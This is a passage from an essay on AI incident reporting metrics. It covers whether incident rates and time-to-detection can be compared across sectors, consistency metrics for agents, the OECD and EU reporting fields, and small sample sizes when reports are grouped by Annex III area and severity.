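The objection seems right about ranking companies by self-reported incidents, but it is much weaker against sector totals and against figures that an authority can check in logs.

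### Can very different uses share a metric?

Different uses of AI have no common unit, so a single incident rate for "AI" would mean little. Metrics based on time partly avoid this problem because time is measured in the same units in every sector, but they can still mislead. Sidhu and colleagues note that harms without a clear beginning may take longer to detect. If a cloud company finds an outage in four minutes and a hiring vendor finds a bias in four months, the difference doesn't show that the hiring vendor was careless.

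The same difficulty arises with agents. Rabanser and colleagues value agents that take the same steps each time, because auditors can then follow what the agents did, but they accept that such consistency may be undesirable in creative work and suggest leaving the metric out there. An agent can also rank first only because the test contains many tasks of a kind it does well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a statistical method, variance component analysis, for checking whether an apparent difference between agents depends on the task.

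The best answer to the objection is to share definitions without merging results. Every provider could measure time to detection the same way, and authorities could then compare hiring tools only with other hiring tools. The OECD's optional fields for industry, business function and task would help group systems this way. The EU form lacks these fields, but for systems in the EU database, the registration number would identify the use.

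Narrower groups also contain fewer incidents. If authorities received 60 reports in a year and divided them among the eight areas of Annex III and three levels of severity, the average group would contain two or three reports. Early statistics would therefore have to use broad groups, such as all hiring tools or all credit-scoring tools.
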